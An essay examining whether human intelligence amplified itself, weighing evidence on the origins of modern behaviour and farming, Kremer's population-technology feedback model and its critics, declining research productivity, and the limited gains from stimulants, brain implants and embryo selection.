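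Genetics gives little support to Klein's idea, which predicts a sudden change that soon affected everyone. Klein pointed to a newly discovered gene whose damaged form impairs language, but American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* notes that the human variant was later found in Neanderthal DNA. Timing is another problem. By most estimates, the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoe-San peoples began to separate from those of other living people at least 200,000 years ago, yet all living peoples have language and art. Later contact could have spread a mutation between these groups, but the simpler explanation is that the necessary abilities came before the split.

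### Scattered finds

In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued that archaeologists saw a revolution because they paid too little attention to Africa. Blades, bone tools, long-distance trade and the regular use of pigment appear there tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, at sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks inferred that Africans assembled modern behaviour gradually and later took it to other continents.

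Klein offered other explanations for the early finds. Barbed bone harpoons from the Congo came from layers about 90,000 years old, but they showed less wear than the animal bones around them, so they might have slipped down from younger layers. The engraved ochre from Blombos, about 77,000 years old, might be the work of "an occasional premodern Leonardo". He asked for large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers, and said that numerous modern artefacts much older than 45,000 years would refute him.

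Archaeologists have since come close to meeting that standard. In 2010, a team described 270 fragments of ostrich eggshell from Diepkloof in South Africa, about 60,000 years old and engraved with a few repeated patterns. In 2021, another team reported 33 shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco that are at least 142,000 years old. According to American Scientist, pigments, perforated beads and burials associated with Neanderthals count against the idea that symbols were unique to our species. A sudden awakening about 45,000 years ago now looks unlikely.

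But the finds don't show steady progress either. In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different periods. There were also long stretches with little change or accumulation. They think people had similar mental capacities throughout but used them differently depending on their circumstances, especially population size and contact between populations.

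This patchwork is what we would expect from low population density, since small, isolated groups can lose skills that are hard to copy. But *The origins of human cumulative culture* adds that separate populations could combine their innovations when they met. Human anatomy may also have combined features from separate populations. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* describes modern features appearing piecemeal in early fossils, which vary widely in form.

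Klein objects that nobody has explained why populations should have crossed a threshold when they did. Most of Africa was in severe drought between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, and its population seems to have shrunk. This is a good objection to the idea of a population boom 45,000 years ago, but it is weaker against Scerri and Will, who don't believe there was a single threshold at that date.

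Missing artefacts are also uncertain evidence of missing abilities. Some living foragers, with fully modern minds, own few things that would survive in the ground. But Steven Mithen, whom Stibbard-Hawkes quotes, finds it unlikely that people would have made tattoos, ice carvings and sand paintings but nothing symbolic in bone or stone. Even so, Longrich, in *When did humans evolve to become fully human*, is right to separate skulls and genes, which are evidence about brains, from artefacts, which are evidence about culture. Still, *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that cultural innovations came first and caused some of the changes in our genes.

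### A bad climate for farmers

None of these explanations shows why farming began when it did. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that the last glacial period was too dry, too low in carbon dioxide and, above all, too variable in climate for farming.

Greenland ice shows that temperatures and dust levels swung sharply during the glacial period, on every timescale from a thousand years down to about ten, the shortest that can be measured in the ice. Places nearer the equator also had large swings. Sea temperatures off central California varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene.

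Farmers are vulnerable to such swings because they depend on a few crops. Even now, bad weather destroys roughly a tenth of a typical country's harvest. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts as severe as those now seen once a century might have come once a decade in glacial times. At that rate, a community would have had a 4% chance of going 30 years without such a disaster, compared with 74% at the modern rate. Stored grain can get people through a winter but is little help in a run of bad years. Foragers could switch to whatever had grown well, as Californians later did by gathering acorns from several kinds of oak.

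Plants also had less carbon dioxide during the last glacial period, which slowed their growth. The air contained about 190 parts per million, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene. Leaves had more pores to take in carbon dioxide, but these also lost more water, a serious disadvantage in a dry climate. At the coldest time, land stored a third less carbon than in the Holocene by one calculation and 60% less by another.

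People also needed time to develop farming, because they had to find plants that made a balanced diet, reorganise their year around the harvest and change who did which work. In the foothills of the Zagros Mountains, it took people about 2,000 years to go from gathering wild seeds to living in farming villages. In a glacial climate, conditions would often have changed before people completed this transition.

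The history of the Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, is close to a test of this idea. During a warm period that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. They went back to moving from camp to camp during the Younger Dryas, a cold and unstable period that lasted until 11,600 years ago. Their successors domesticated the same plants once the climate settled. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold period, so a shortage of it can't explain why the Natufians left their villages.

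Other archaeologists think hunger during the Younger Dryas drove the Natufians to plant their first crops. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar swings earlier in the glacial period led to no farming anywhere. The two accounts are partly compatible, since hunger might have made people try planting, but they would still have needed a stable climate to keep it up. People gathered wild cereals beside the Sea of Galilee much earlier, 23,000 years ago. One team thinks they also grew some on a small scale, but if so, the practice didn't last.

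Slow population growth is a weaker explanation for the timing. A population growing at only 0.1% a year increases a thousandfold in about 7,000 years, so hunter-gatherers had time to fill their land long before the Holocene.

### Many beginnings

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, including the five below. The dates are approximate.

| Region | Early crops | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
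| Near East | Wheat and barley | 11,500 |
| Mexico | Squash, then maize | 10,000 |
| Northern China | Millet | 10,000 to 8,000 |
| New Guinea | Taro and bananas | 7,000 |
| Eastern North America | Squash and sunflower | 5,000 |

This timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose that farming was equally likely to begin at any time in the past 50,000 years, or in the past 16,000 in the Americas, where people arrived later. The chance that all five beginnings would fall in the Holocene is then about 1 in 150. If people reached the Americas earlier than that, the chance is even lower.

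There must therefore have been a shared cause, and it is hard to see how it could have been a new mutation. People in Mexico and the Near East had been separated for many thousands of years and would have had to become more intelligent independently at about the same time. A global change in climate affected them all, though the change that led to farming may not have been the one Richerson and colleagues emphasise. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* proposes that stronger seasons led people to invent farming, and claims that this can also explain why early farmers ate less than foragers. Both explanations could be true, since a climate can have harsh winters that come reliably every year.

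Climate can't explain everything that followed. Farming began more than 6,000 years later in some regions than in others, and people in most of western North America and Australia never took it up before Europeans arrived, although much of the land suited it. Even in the Near East, cities appeared thousands of years after farming. Richerson and colleagues describe a "competitive ratchet", in which people who got more food from their land grew more numerous and displaced, bought out or converted their neighbours. Farming would then eventually spread and intensify almost everywhere, but only as fast as people invented better crops, methods and institutions. In Mesopotamia, this process took about 240 generations to produce cities.

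The climate explanation is weakest for the last interglacial, a warm period that began about 130,000 years ago. Some records suggest that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the Holocene has lasted. Carbon dioxide was plentiful, yet nobody is known to have farmed. Richerson and colleagues suggest that people then were probably incapable of it, mentally and culturally, though they also note that other records show a more variable climate. But if Zollikofer and colleagues are right about early brains, a biological inability is harder to accept. A lack of accumulated knowledge is more plausible, since these people would have started with simpler tools and far less experience of processing plants than the Natufians had.

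### The least intelligent species?

Humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", according to Nick Bostrom, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*. He thinks we filled this niche because we got there first. The reasoning is that intelligence evolved slowly, so the first species intelligent enough to start a civilisation would still have been close to the minimum when it did so. In an earlier short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

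In a later online debate, a critic argued that the origins of farming count against this claim. If separate peoples started farming soon after the climate improved, they must already have been intelligent enough to do so, perhaps for tens of thousands of years. Humans might then have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation when it began. A defender replied that an ice age is short by evolutionary standards. The last one lasted roughly 100,000 years, whereas human intelligence took millions of years to evolve.

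The reply is partly convincing. If intelligence had kept rising at the long-term rate of brain growth, it would have risen by only about 0.4 standard deviations in 100,000 years. A species that reached the minimum intelligence just before the ice age would still have been close to that minimum when the ice age ended. But the reply assumes that humans reached the minimum that recently. If they had the necessary intelligence 300,000 years ago, they lived through earlier warm periods without farming. Those periods are evidence of how close humans were to the minimum only if the climate and the available knowledge would have let them farm.

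The minimum intelligence needed also depends on the environment. In a glacial climate, farming may have needed more ingenuity than humans had, but in the Holocene it took much less. Even then, people with the same brains farmed in some suitable places and not in others, so intelligence can't have been the only limit. Less intelligent hominins never had the chance to farm in the Holocene, because *Homo floresiensis* and the Neanderthals had apparently died out well before the climate settled. Bostrom is probably right that humans are nowhere near the most intelligent species that could evolve, but the archaeology doesn't show that they are the least intelligent species that could have built cities.

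### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The last warm period before the Holocene offers the best test of whether climate or brains delayed farming. Researchers would need a year-by-year record of its weather from somewhere with wild cereals and human settlements. If the weather was as stable as in the Holocene, climate alone could not explain the absence of farming. Tools for processing large amounts of seed would then suggest that people had started towards farming. Without such tools, limited knowledge and limited ability would both remain possible reasons. Clear evidence of lasting farming during the glacial period would refute Richerson and colleagues' argument.

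The decisive evidence for Klein's mutation would be a genetic variant that affects brain development, that nearly all living people share and that spread about 50,000 years ago. More skulls from 115,000 to 36,000 years ago, especially children's, would show whether brain shape was still changing. Ancient DNA from Africans of that period would help with both questions and could also reveal when populations grew, shrank or mixed, but DNA decays quickly in hot climates. If beads and engravings became common where groups were in contact and disappeared where they became isolated, without any change in brain-related genes, population would be the better explanation.

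## Did humanity as a whole amplify its intelligence in the end?

Societies can now do things that no society could do 10,000 years ago, such as vaccinating children against measles or predicting an eclipse to the second, although human brains have hardly changed. If intelligence means what a whole society can do, humanity has amplified it enormously. For most of history the gains also seem to have come faster and faster, as they would in a feedback loop. The best-known account of that loop comes from economics and doesn't require brains to improve.

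### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines two assumptions. The first is that more people produce more ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions. Inventing a better plough also takes no more work for a million farmers than for a thousand, because one farmer can use the idea without leaving less of it for the others. The second assumption, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that ideas support more people. When farmers learn to grow more food, the population rises until each person is no better fed than before.

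In Kremer's model, output is *ANᵅ*, where *A* is the level of technology, *N* is the population and *α* is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is therefore *A*/*N*¹⁻ᵅ. If this always returns to subsistence, the population grows 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology. Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − *α*, the share of output that goes to landowners, is a third, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Technology itself grows at a rate proportional to *N*, because people are the source of ideas. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to *N* as well, and the number of people added each year is proportional to *N*²:

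d*N*/d*t* = *kN*²

The Malthusian assumption has reasonable support. Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) compared countries between AD 1 and 1500 and found that those with better land and technology had denser populations but were not noticeably richer. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) likewise treats it as a basic fact of economic history that living standards barely rose for thousands of years while technology and population grew.

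### Half the time on one doubling

Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage rate rises with size. Dividing the equation by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *k*, every year. Going from *N* to 2*N* therefore takes

1/(*kN*) − 1/(2*kN*) = 1/(2*kN*)

years. The next doubling starts from 2*N*, so it takes 1/(4*kN*) years, which is half as long.

Suppose a population starts at one million and its first doubling takes 100,000 years. Thirteen doublings bring it to 8.2 billion, close to the present world population.

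| Doubling | Years it takes | Total years so far | Population at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2 million |
| 2nd | 50,000 | 150,000 | 4 million |
| 5th | 6,250 | 193,750 | 32 million |
| 10th | 195 | 199,805 | 1 billion |
| 13th | 24 | 199,976 | 8.2 billion |

The whole rise takes just under 200,000 years, and the first doubling takes half of that. At the start, the population grows by 0.0005% a year, so a group of 1,000 people gains one member every eight generations, which is too slow for anyone to notice even with a written census. The population stays below 32 million for 97% of the time, and an observer who arrived at a random time would almost certainly conclude that nothing was happening. Long stagnation is therefore only weak evidence against a feedback loop.

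The acceleration disappears if we count years of human life instead of calendar years. Each doubling contains the same number of years lived, about 139 billion in this example, because it involves twice as many people as the previous doubling and takes half as long. The first doubling takes up half of the calendar time but only a thirteenth of all the years lived. In Kremer's simple model, then, people never get better at having ideas. The population becomes more inventive only because it has more members, which is very different from Good's machine, which would redesign itself.

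The equation also implies that the population becomes infinite, in this example 24 years after the thirteenth doubling. Long before that, the population would have to grow faster than people can have children. A fourteenth doubling in 12 years would require each couple to raise about eight children to adulthood. Ord's result about generation time also rules out an infinite population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population data and announced, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A few weeks before that date, the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

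### Kremer's tests

If the model is right, the population's growth rate divided by its size should be about the same in every period. The table shows this ratio for some of the estimates that Kremer used.

| Start of period | People (millions) | Growth per year | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.00044% | 0.44 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
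| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% | 0.41 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

Most of the figures in the last column lie between 0.3 and 1.1, a good match given that the population grew more than 4,000-fold. Across all 37 periods, Kremer found that an extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and that the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population.

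However, the figure for 4000 BC is nearly 20 times too high. Growth was so slow then that even an error this large barely affects the fit, which depends mostly on recent centuries. Kremer suggests that the population may have grown faster in early times through settling new land or biological evolution, and that the apparent break might be chance. The spread of farming seems a more obvious explanation.

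There is a fairly strong argument that people, and not just existing ideas, were needed to drive the feedback loop. Kremer calculates that if existing technology alone had driven new technology, with population rising as a result, doubling the level of technology would have made it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up in this way.

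Kremer also looked for societies that could not have learned from one another. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and largely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed technology faster. By 1500, the larger regions did have more advanced technology, in exact order of land area. Kremer puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if one includes tiny Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

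| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania would hardly change, but it gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It matches the Old World only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in the historical data. The odds also assume that nothing else about the regions mattered, but the Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, and people reached the Americas last. Five regions are too few to separate the influence of these factors from that of population.

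### One acceleration or several jumps?

Real history has been less smooth than Kremer's equation implies. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to the value of world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect everything that followed. Of his 20 simulated histories, one took off by 3000 BC, while others still hadn't by AD 5000. If the loop works like this, the date of the take-off depended a good deal on luck.

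Starting from actual output in 2019, Roodman's model predicts that output will reach infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. He reads this as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a forecast. The model also fits the last two centuries badly. When he fitted it only to earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Since 1990, growth has been slower than it predicted. The nineteenth century was unusual even for a world where growth was already accelerating.

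*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the past two million years as three periods, each with its own steady growth rate, rather than as continuous acceleration. World output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which took over around 4900 BC. In Hanson's preferred version, industry would eventually double it every 6.3 years. Each new mode might have been impossible until the economy reached a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, growth did not speed itself up for most of prehistory, but people were slowly approaching the point where faster growth could begin.

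Hanson's curve misses the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, but it should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters. Its industrial mode, in which output approaches a doubling every six years, also looks doubtful now. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, and shows no sign of approaching the six-year rate.

All these models depend on early figures that may be little better than guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's data aren't an independent check, since his early output figures are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. Garfinkel also examined archaeological data and found that the better-founded series,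 if anything, counted slightly against hyperbolic growth. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well. He adds that Kremer probably gives innovation too much credit for growth before then, some of which came from clearing land and spreading existing crops.

In a reply, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, since a 50% error in the starting population would change the conclusion. But he argued that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. A model with several separate growth rates has more ways to fit noisy data, so it needs more support, and growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, when the figures get better. Garfinkel answered that a one-off transition lasting several centuries would look much the same. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas,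 which could happen only once, also raised populations elsewhere after 1500.

The data can't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or went through separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* suggests that perfect records might show some periods of smooth acceleration and others more like separate modes, which seems likely. Growth is clearly far faster now than it was 10,000 years ago, and it sped up too quickly for genetic change in the brain to be the main reason.

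### Writing, printing and science

Over time, people found better ways to store, copy and correct their knowledge, but Kremer's model treats a person in 3000 BC and a person in 1900 as equally good sources of ideas.

Writing first changed how people stored knowledge. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the people who could build it died, but a written text can outlive everyone who understands it. Mesopotamians began writing about 5,000 years ago, mainly to keep accounts. Their script, cuneiform, fell out of use in the first century AD, and nobody could read it until scholars deciphered it in the nineteenth century. The texts included nearly 4,000-year-old methods for solving quadratic equations.

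Copying by hand remained slow and unreliable. If each scribe works from the previous scribe's copy and gets 1% of the figures in a table wrong, about 18% will be wrong after 20 copies. Printing with movable type, which spread through Europe from the 1450s, gave every reader a copy only one step from the original, and it was much faster. Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimate that western Europe produced about three million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century.

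Printing could also spread mistakes. In 1631, the king's printers in London left out a "not" and issued Bibles that commanded adultery. But because copies were identical, readers could report an error on a particular line, and the printer could correct it in the next edition. Abraham Ortelius improved his 1570 atlas in this way, using corrections and new maps that readers sent him. In terms of Henrich's model of skill, printing reduced the copying loss and let far more people learn from the best source.

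Dittmar (2011) found that European cities with a printing press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than similar cities without one, although they hadn't grown faster before. That is good evidence that printing helped cities grow. But printing can't have been enough to start an industrial revolution, because printers in China were using carved wooden blocks by the ninth century and movable type by the eleventh, centuries before industrialization began anywhere.

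Organised science made correcting mistakes part of a scientist's work. From 1665, the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* gave people a place to claim credit for discoveries, which encouraged them to publish instead of keeping secrets. Publishing also let rivals check the work and earn credit by finding mistakes. According to figures Hanson takes from the historian Derek de Solla Price, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world economic output took about a century to double. Hanson cautiously suggests that networks of specialists exchanging written results may have made industrial growth so fast. Earlier techniques had mostly spread with seeds and tools.

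These inventions came late, and most people couldn't use them at first. In 1820, only about one adult in eight could read. The inventions also did little to speed up the last step, getting knowledge into a brain. Adults read silently at about 240 words a minute, less than twice the speed of ordinary speech.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's loop depends on each improvement in technology producing more people. This stopped happening when people became rich enough to want fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, which allows for this change, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children, partly because time away from work costs them more and partly because they spend more on educating each child.

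World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Growth in output per person hasn't offset the slowdown in population growth. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the economic growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900, after rising over the long run.

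When births fall, the number of inventors doesn't have to fall immediately, because societies can train more of their people as researchers. They did so on a large scale, but each researcher seemed to achieve less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate of American productivity by the amount of research behind it. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity grew no faster, so growth per researcher had halved about every 13 years. They found the same pattern in particular industries. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

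Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a model in 1995 that explains how this can happen. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets it out, technology *A* improves each year by

δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. If λ is below 1, researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If β is above 0, the best ideas go first and later ones are harder to find, which they call "fishing out". When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n*, technology grows at λ*n*/β. When it stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage every year.

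Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3 for the whole economy, assuming that λ is 1. The number of researchers then has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%. This estimate also affects the earlier argument about hyperbolic growth, because in Kremer's general model the population's growth rate is proportional to *N* raised to the power λ minus β times land's share of output. If land's share is a third and β is 3, the power is zero and growth is exponential. If land's share is a tenth, as Kremer suggests it might be once capital is included, the power is 0.7 and growth still accelerates. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model can stop producing hyperbolic growth when recent data are used. However, an estimate based on modern research may not apply to Bronze Age farmers.

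Other economists question whether ideas are getting harder to find. Measuring progress in percentages makes a decline in research productivity more likely, because a rise from 200 to 201 counts half as much as one from 100 to 101. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that productivity has risen by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If so, research productivity would have fallen less steeply, but progress still wouldn't be accelerating.

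Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) make a more direct objection in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They found that patents per researcher at American firms rose over 45 years, and that the link between patents and a firm's growth stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents declined. This seriously challenges the idea that inventors are running out of things to invent. But firms can split one invention into several patents, and many ideas that raise productivity are never patented.

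Counting published research has the same problem. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) cites an estimate that scientific output doubles every nine years, but nobody thinks understanding doubles that quickly. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reported that papers and patents had become much less likely to displace earlier work. Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that much of the apparent decline came from older papers whose references were missing from the database.

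Research might become harder even if good ideas are plentiful. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones argues that newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, so they either study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Specialists then need teams to cover what each of them doesn't know. Among American inventors, he found that each decade the age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and team size by about 17%. This is a milder form of Mesoudi's learning problem, since progress takes more effort but doesn't stop.

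Longer training could also reflect how universities and funders work. And the amount to learn can shrink, because a good theory can replace many separate facts and a scientific revolution can make much of the old material unnecessary. Jones and Weinberg (2011) found that the share of Nobel-winning physicists who had done their winning work by age 30 peaked in the early 1920s, when quantum mechanics was new and its founders had little earlier work to master. By the end of the century, such early success had become very rare. Physicists by then had far better libraries and instruments, but they still had to learn the subject with brains much like those of their Ice Age ancestors.

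## Can people now change their own genes and brains fast enough?

For almost all of history, people who wanted a better brain could not see what to change or reach it. Biologists now have much of that access. They can read an embryo's genome from a few of its cells, rewrite chosen letters of DNA, and record from single neurons in someone who is awake. But to start an intelligence explosion, a method must quickly make people much better at developing the next one. Methods that work on adults are quick but have so far added little, while those that work on embryos might add more but can't help develop the next method until the embryos have grown up.

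### Drugs and implants

Stimulants work within an hour or two. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of three drugs in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect.

On harder problems, these drugs may make people perform worse. Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 healthy adults to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. After taking one of the same three drugs, people spent longer on the problems and made more moves, but the sets they chose were worth less than after a placebo.

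Each dose of a stimulant wears off and the next one acts on the same brain, so the gains don't build on each other. A stimulant might help a researcher concentrate and discover a better drug sooner. But doctors have prescribed amphetamine since the 1930s and methylphenidate since the 1950s, and neither has led to a drug that makes healthy people much more intelligent.

Brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer, have done far more for disabled people. Card and colleagues (2024) reported on a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his brain, and a computer translated the signals into words as he tried to speak. It got 97.5% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, and he could hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, compared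 with about 150 for healthy people.

Implants that send signals into the brain are closer to what self-amplification would need. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They recorded the activity that accompanied correct answers in a picture-memory task, then stimulated the region with a pattern modelled on that activity. Scores rose by about a third. The study was small and the task was narrow, and because epilepsy often damages memory, a healthy brain might gain less.

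No published trial has shown that a brain implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning, and the risk of bleeding or infection makes such a trial hard to justify. Engineers can improve electrodes and software every year, so implants might one day help people design better implants in quick succession, but engineers would first have to find out which signals make someone think better.

### Choosing among embryos

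Fertility treatment often produces several embryos, and parents can use DNA tests to choose among them. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and computes its polygenic score for intelligence, and the clinic implants the embryo with the highest score. This doesn't change any genes, which is why Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects to the term "genetic optimization".

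The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is

gain = *m* × *s* × *a*

Here *m* is how far, on average, the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean. It is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The spread of scores among siblings, *s*, is about 0.71 times the spread in the whole population, because only about half the genetic variation lies within families. The score's accuracy within families, *a*, is the average difference in IQ between siblings whose scores differ by one population standard deviation.

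Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that accounted for 4.3% of the variance in intelligence among 919 young Greek men. That is a correlation of 0.21, so a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an IQ about 0.21 × 15 = 3.1 points higher. For ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 1.54 × 0.71 × 3.1 = 3.4 points. They also simulated embryos by combining the genomes of randomly paired people and found average gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

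In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics claimed a gain more than twice as large. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's white paper puts the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos at 14.3 points. But parents who don't screen get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the benefit is half that gap, or about 7 points. Nucleus says its score accounts for 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, which is a correlation of 0.44. The formula then gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is sound, but the 19% is in doubt.

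Nucleus tested its score against a 13-question reasoning test, then adjusted the result upwards because such a short test is unreliable. If people's results correlate at about 0.6 on a retest, as Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020) found, the gain without the adjustment would be about 5.5 points. Some adjustment is reasonable, since a child's ability doesn't depend on how noisy a test was. But the adjustment assumes that a few minutes of verbal and numerical puzzles measure general intelligence.

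The table shows how much better the scores could get. The third row uses an estimate from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long online cost-benefit analysis, that common genetic variants account for at least 33% of the differences in current test scores. The last row assumes a perfect score and inherited differences between siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, a figure from a simulation described in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).

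| What the score captures | *a*, in IQ points | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was possible in 2019 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| What Nucleus claims in 2026 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| The effects of all common variants | 8.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| All inherited differences | 10.6 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Each additional embryo to choose from adds less than the last. Karavani and colleagues estimate that choosing from 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from choosing from ten.

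Individual results also vary greatly around these averages by chance. In one optimistic example, Karavani and colleagues assumed that the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence. A child of average parents, selected from ten embryos, would still have a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* describes a check on real families with about ten adult children each. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, even though height scores were much more accurate than intelligence scores.

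The best embryo may also fail to become a baby, because it may not survive freezing, may not implant, or may miscarry. Using the scores available in 2016, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated an expected gain of about 3 points before such losses. After allowing for them in two groups of real patients, the gain fell to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. If Nucleus's 7 points shrank in the same proportion, between 0.9 and 1.6 would remain. Young, fertile couples would lose less, because they usually get more healthy embryos.

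### A turn of 25 years

A child born from an embryo selected today will not be doing research until about 2050, because growing up and training take about 25 years. If every child gained 7 IQ points, average intelligence would rise about as fast as IQ scores did for much of the twentieth century. That earlier rise, known as the Flynn effect, added roughly 7.5 points in 25 years across whole populations and did not cause an intelligence explosion.

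Embryo selection might matter more by increasing the number of exceptional people. If the spread of scores stays the same, raising the average by 7 points makes IQs above 145 about four times as common. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, IVF will probably never account for more than about 10% of American births. At that level of use, the number of people above 145 would rise by about a third. This would be valuable, but world population growth since 2000 has probably increased the number of such people by a similar proportion.

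More intelligent scientists could collect better genetic data and find ways to make more eggs, which would increase the next generation's gain. But a genetic score can't predict more than the inherited part of differences in intelligence, so the gain from ten embryos couldn't exceed about 11.5 points under the assumptions in the table. Gains could still accumulate if selected people had children together and selected again. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years, and larger effects over several generations.

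### Several generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom also proposed a way to select repeatedly without waiting for each generation to grow up. Researchers would score a batch of embryos, turn stem cells from the best ones into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make the next batch. They would implant an embryo only after many rounds. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the cells might mature within six months, about a fiftieth of a human generation. Ten rounds at 7 points each would add 70 points in five years.

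The real gain would be smaller, because each round of selection uses up some of the genetic variation. Crossing close relatives also brings harmful recessive variants together. To avoid this, researchers would need to select partly against those variants or use many donors, which would make the child less closely related to the parents who raised it.

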